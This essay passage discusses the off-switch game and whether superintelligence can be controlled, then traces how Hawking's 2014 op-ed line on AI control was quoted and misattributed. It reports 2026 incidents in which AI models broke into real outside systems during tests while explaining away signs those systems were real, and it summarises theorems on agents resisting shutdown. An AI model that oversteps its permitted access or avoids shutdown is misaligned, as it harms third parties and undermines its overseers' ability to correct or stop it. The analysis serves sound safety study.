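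Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors discuss this limit, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give its passenger an off switch. In their model of human error, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, which strengthens the case for the machine deferring to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped such assumptions and worked out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

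The philosopher Sven Neth argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that the result is more fragile than this. One of his objections is that a machine might not value learning what people want. The game relies on a theorem, proved by the same I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome can rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. An agent that merely doubts it will update correctly can do so too. Real machines will probably only approximate exact updating, because it is so demanding.

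Neth's other objection is that people send misleading signals. A machine called Rob can book a hotel for Alice that is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first and following her answer is worth 40.5. If the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better not to defer to it. Listening to Alice does not reduce the payoff in this example, so Rob could still hear her answer and then book the hotel whatever she says.

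Rob would sometimes be right to overrule a confused person. But the game was meant to spare designers the hopeless job of writing down human preferences exactly. Once signals can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and Neth suspects that these are just as hard to get right. He imagines a machine that is fairly sure people would accept a permanently orange sky in exchange for stopping climate change, and goes ahead without asking.

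Better human judgement would not remove the difficulty entirely. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine has information that the person lacks, and it sometimes does best to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. A superintelligence would have a lot of such information. *The shutdown problem* (2024) does not assume that the machine is trying to help anyone. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

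The off-switch game therefore suggests that AI can be controlled under certain conditions. A machine will let people switch it off if it really aims at their good, has suitable doubts about what that is and trusts their judgement enough. The first condition is a form of alignment, so this approach to control depends on having already solved part of the alignment problem. Neth adds that nothing in the design of current AI models obviously makes them maximise expected utility, so engineers can't assume that the theorem applies to these models.

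### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In July the company had described the first three as closer to operational failures. After closer study it concluded that the models had also been at fault, because they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

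Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Another broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. These incidents are failures of alignment more than cases of machines resisting control, but human oversight also had gaps. Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe, and it did not discover a January incident until August.

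OpenAI had a similar scare when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company now trains these models without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

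Halting a job quickly is useful, but someone has to give the order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the assumptions behind simply switching a machine off: people recognise the danger in time, they can reach the parts responsible, and stopping those parts won't create a greater hazard. The first assumption did not hold in Anthropic's January incident, which nobody noticed for months. A more capable system might also have set other systems or people to work before anyone stopped it, in which case switching it off would not undo what it had begun.

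Neither company's experience settles whether superintelligence can be controlled. The break-ins don't show that control is impossible, because better isolation would have prevented them, and Anthropic's newer models behaved recklessly less often in a reconstruction, though still at a worrying rate. OpenAI's pause showed that a company can stop its own work on models that are not trying to prevent it. It doesn't show that people could stop a machine that understood the halting system better than its designers and had a reason to defeat it, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they could. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, describes rigorous safety arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power as something the company is still working towards.

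In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI article of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow. Control would then depend partly on how capable a machine people choose to build. But the limits would have to bind every developer, because a single laboratory that ignored them could still build a machine that nobody knew how to control.

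## How the line was repeated and credited

Soon after the op-ed appeared in The Independent, some coverage named only Hawking among its four authors. TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (5 May 2014) mentions the others only as "three colleagues". Despite that title, the op-ed is not about robots, though it touches on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Six days later, Payne's *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (2014), on the robotics website Robohub, quoted the op-ed's opening sentences and gave a link, but named no author besides Hawking.

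The text of TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* is more careful than its headline. Its writer, Michael Rougeau, names all four authors and quotes the line in full, but by the end he credits only Hawking, who "names four organizations" working on the problem. Rougeau also writes that computers more powerful than the brain are likely in "the coming decades". The four authors used that phrase about progress in general and set no date for such machines.

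Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, complains about a Daily Mail headline of the same kind, "Stephen Hawking Warns That Rise of Robots May Be Disastrous for Mankind". He writes that such articles usually picture an armed robot and suggest that machines will become conscious or evil and attack people. He worries instead about a machine that is very good at reaching goals people don't share, which would need only an internet connection, not a body. He also blames the press for quoting people out of context, so that researchers who know each other's views only from the news think they disagree more than they do.

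Tegmark was one of the co-authors the headline leaves out, but he does not complain about the omission. He had asked Hawking to sign, so headlines about Hawking were predictable.

### Effect on public debate

The stories from May support Tegmark's claim that the op-ed started the press interest of 2014, but interest later that year had other causes too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and he must have written most of it before the op-ed appeared. In August Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

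In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a quotation that the fact-checking site Snopes has confirmed. He explained that AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. This remark is much blunter than the op-ed's line. Hawking names an outcome and does not mention who controls AI, whereas the line is only about what the outcome depends on. He made the remark alone, so crediting only him is correct here.

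Accounts differ on who followed whom. In a 2015 talk, Hawking said that Musk, Bill Gates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had "echoed my concerns". Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* reports that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. The article quotes Tegmark at length, but the initiative it describes is the Future of Life Institute, and it does not mention the op-ed.

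The institute's next big project was an open letter on AI research, which it made public on 12 January 2015 after circulating it at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first, including Hawking, Musk, Russell and Peter Norvig. The letter reuses the op-ed's sentence about civilisation as a product of human intelligence but leaves out the hope of ending war.

The letter does not contain the line. It calls for AI systems to "do what we want them to do", which is closer to alignment than to control. But the research agenda that came with it has a heading for control, explained by the question "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" This is a practical version of "whether it can be controlled at all".

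Musk also gave the institute $10 million, and according to Scientific American it received hundreds of research proposals and funded dozens of them. The op-ed's complaint that little serious research was under way was soon out of date. But the op-ed doesn't account for all of this, because the institute was behind both the op-ed and the letter, and might have organised the letter anyway. Most likely, the op-ed started the year's coverage and Bostrom, Musk and the BBC interview kept it going. The op-ed also gave the institute an early success and some sentences to reuse.

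### Hawking's own reuse of the passage

Hawking repeated most of the op-ed, including the line, in a talk at a Google conference near London. In *Hawking AI speech*, Tegmark (2015) wrote on 13 May that Hawking had "just" given the talk, which Tegmark thought of as "A Brief History of Intelligence". *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, a page of quotations on a university website, identifies the event as Zeitgeist 2015 but dates it to 30 March. May is more likely, because Tegmark was writing at the time.

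The transcript in *Making AI Could Be the Biggest and Last Event in Human History* (2021) comes from an obscure blog that gives no date or place, but it is almost certainly of the same talk. The speaker says he has given "a brief history of intelligence", and he ends with the race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people use it. The page of quotations also attributes that remark to Zeitgeist.

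The line then appeared in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which Hawking (2018) was still working on when he died. A text on a website of the University of Science and Technology of China, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, could pass for a speech, but it is the ninth chapter of this book. The chapter has the line word for word, while several sentences near it differ from the op-ed. Hawking had already made these changes in the 2015 talk:

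| Subject | Op-ed, 2014 | Talk, 2015, and book, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the economy | "both great wealth and great dislocation" | "both great prosperity and equality" |
| Weapons that people cannot understand | AI might develop them | AI might use them to subdue people |
| Research on the risks | Little, outside a few institutes | The same, but "this is now changing" |
| The line about control | "Whereas the short-term impact..." | Unchanged |

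The change from "dislocation" to "equality" matters most. In the op-ed, economic upheaval was one of the two nearer dangers that illustrated the first half of the line. In the talk and the book, AI's economic effect is a promise instead, which leaves autonomous weapons as the main example of why it matters who controls AI. Hawking expanded the part on weapons by asking whether people should arm systems that they might be unable to control in the long term, which connected the two halves of the line more closely than the op-ed had.

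Hawking seems to have worked from the Huffington Post's text or a draft of it. The talk and the book both have "worst mistake ever", where The Independent printed "worst mistake in history". They also keep the aliens' text message and the "small" institutes, both of which The Independent changed.

Neither the transcript nor the chapter mentions Russell, Tegmark or Wilczek. The chapter also repeats part of the January 2015 open letter, and it says it is important for everybody to know that AI researchers are thinking seriously about ethics. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who signed the letter, had said almost exactly this to *New Scientist* that month, with "I think" where the book has "We think".

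This may not have been Hawking's doing. According to the publisher's note, the book draws on his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and his colleagues, family and estate helped to complete it. The 2015 talk is therefore better evidence than the book is that Hawking himself was happy to present the line as his own. Tegmark, who would have recognised the text, called the talk inspiring and did not object to it.

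Crediting the line to Hawking alone is partly understandable, because *Brief Answers* carries only his name. The chapter has also been on sale since September 2022 as a £5.99 booklet, Hachette UK's *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* But this doesn't excuse anyone who cites The Independent, because the article there has four authors. An accurate credit would give the line to all four in 2014 and add, if it matters, that Hawking used it again.

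### Shortened quotations

The op-ed's most popular sentence has been distorted more than the line about control. TED, the conference organisation, quotes Hawking as saying that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and that "it might also be the last", and gives The Independent as its source. World Science Festival's *Caution* (2015), the announcement of an event on robots, also credits the second part to him alone. Both omit the ending, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", which makes a conditional warning read like a prediction.

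Hawking kept the condition when he repeated the claim in 2016. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said that creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, and could also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. He was speaking at the opening of a research centre set up to study those risks.

The line is hard to shorten because a sentence that begins with "Whereas" needs its second clause. One person entered it in a competition for short arguments about AI safety, labelled it "For policymakers", and kept both halves and all four names. It suits that audience because it takes a few seconds to read, requires no technical knowledge, and starts from the question of who should control a technology, which politicians already deal with.

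The second half can stand alone, but its meaning then changes slightly. "The long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all" leaves out governments, armies and companies. A minister who reads only this might conclude that the problem is entirely one for engineers, and that laws on weapons or on the market power of AI companies are irrelevant. The full line at least shows that there are two problems.

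### The BBC remark and the 2026 revival

Journalists have used the BBC remark much more than the op-ed line, and Hawking helped to spread it. China Daily (2017) reported that he repeated the remark in a video talk to a technology conference in Beijing. The New York Post ran a story about it in May 2023, which led Snopes to check it. Jones's *Professor Stephen Hawking believed AI would bring about the end of humanity* (2024) misdated it to 2012. It also appears in LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died*, published after disturbing videos of him spread.

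*Brief Answers* makes it easy to confuse Hawking's BBC remark with the line. Two paragraphs before the line, the chapter repeats what he said about slow biological evolution, but without the words about the end of the human race. Readers therefore find both warnings within a page or so, in the same voice, without being told that one came from an interview and the other from an article by four people.

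Hawking's warnings returned to the news in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

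Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking’s 2014 Warning About AI Resurfaces* connects the resignation to Hawking. Its headline could refer to the op-ed, but the article describes his warning from the BBC interview, mostly in paraphrase, quoting the words "slow biological evolution". It adds that in *Brief Answers* Hawking urged scientists and governments to control AI development strictly. In the chapter on AI, Hawking does call for an end to the arms race in autonomous weapons, but otherwise he asks for research and says that researchers must work to create "AI that can be controlled". Bored Panda presents controllability, a property that a machine should have, as control that governments should exercise, which is close to confusing the two halves of the line.

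LADbible published its own article, which InoSMI ran in Russian on 26 September as *Угроза для человечества* (2026). The Russian text paraphrases Hawking's BBC interview and mentions another with *Wired*. It calls the BBC interview one of his last, although he lived for more than three years after it. The headline says his eerie prophecy is starting to come true, but the article says the industry's warnings don't prove this. The text doesn't include the line or mention the op-ed.

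The line would have fitted Coxon's complaint better than the BBC remark does, because he was concerned with both who controls AI and whether anyone can. According to Bored Panda, he accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly and warned that their systems could soon hack anything and gain real power and resources.
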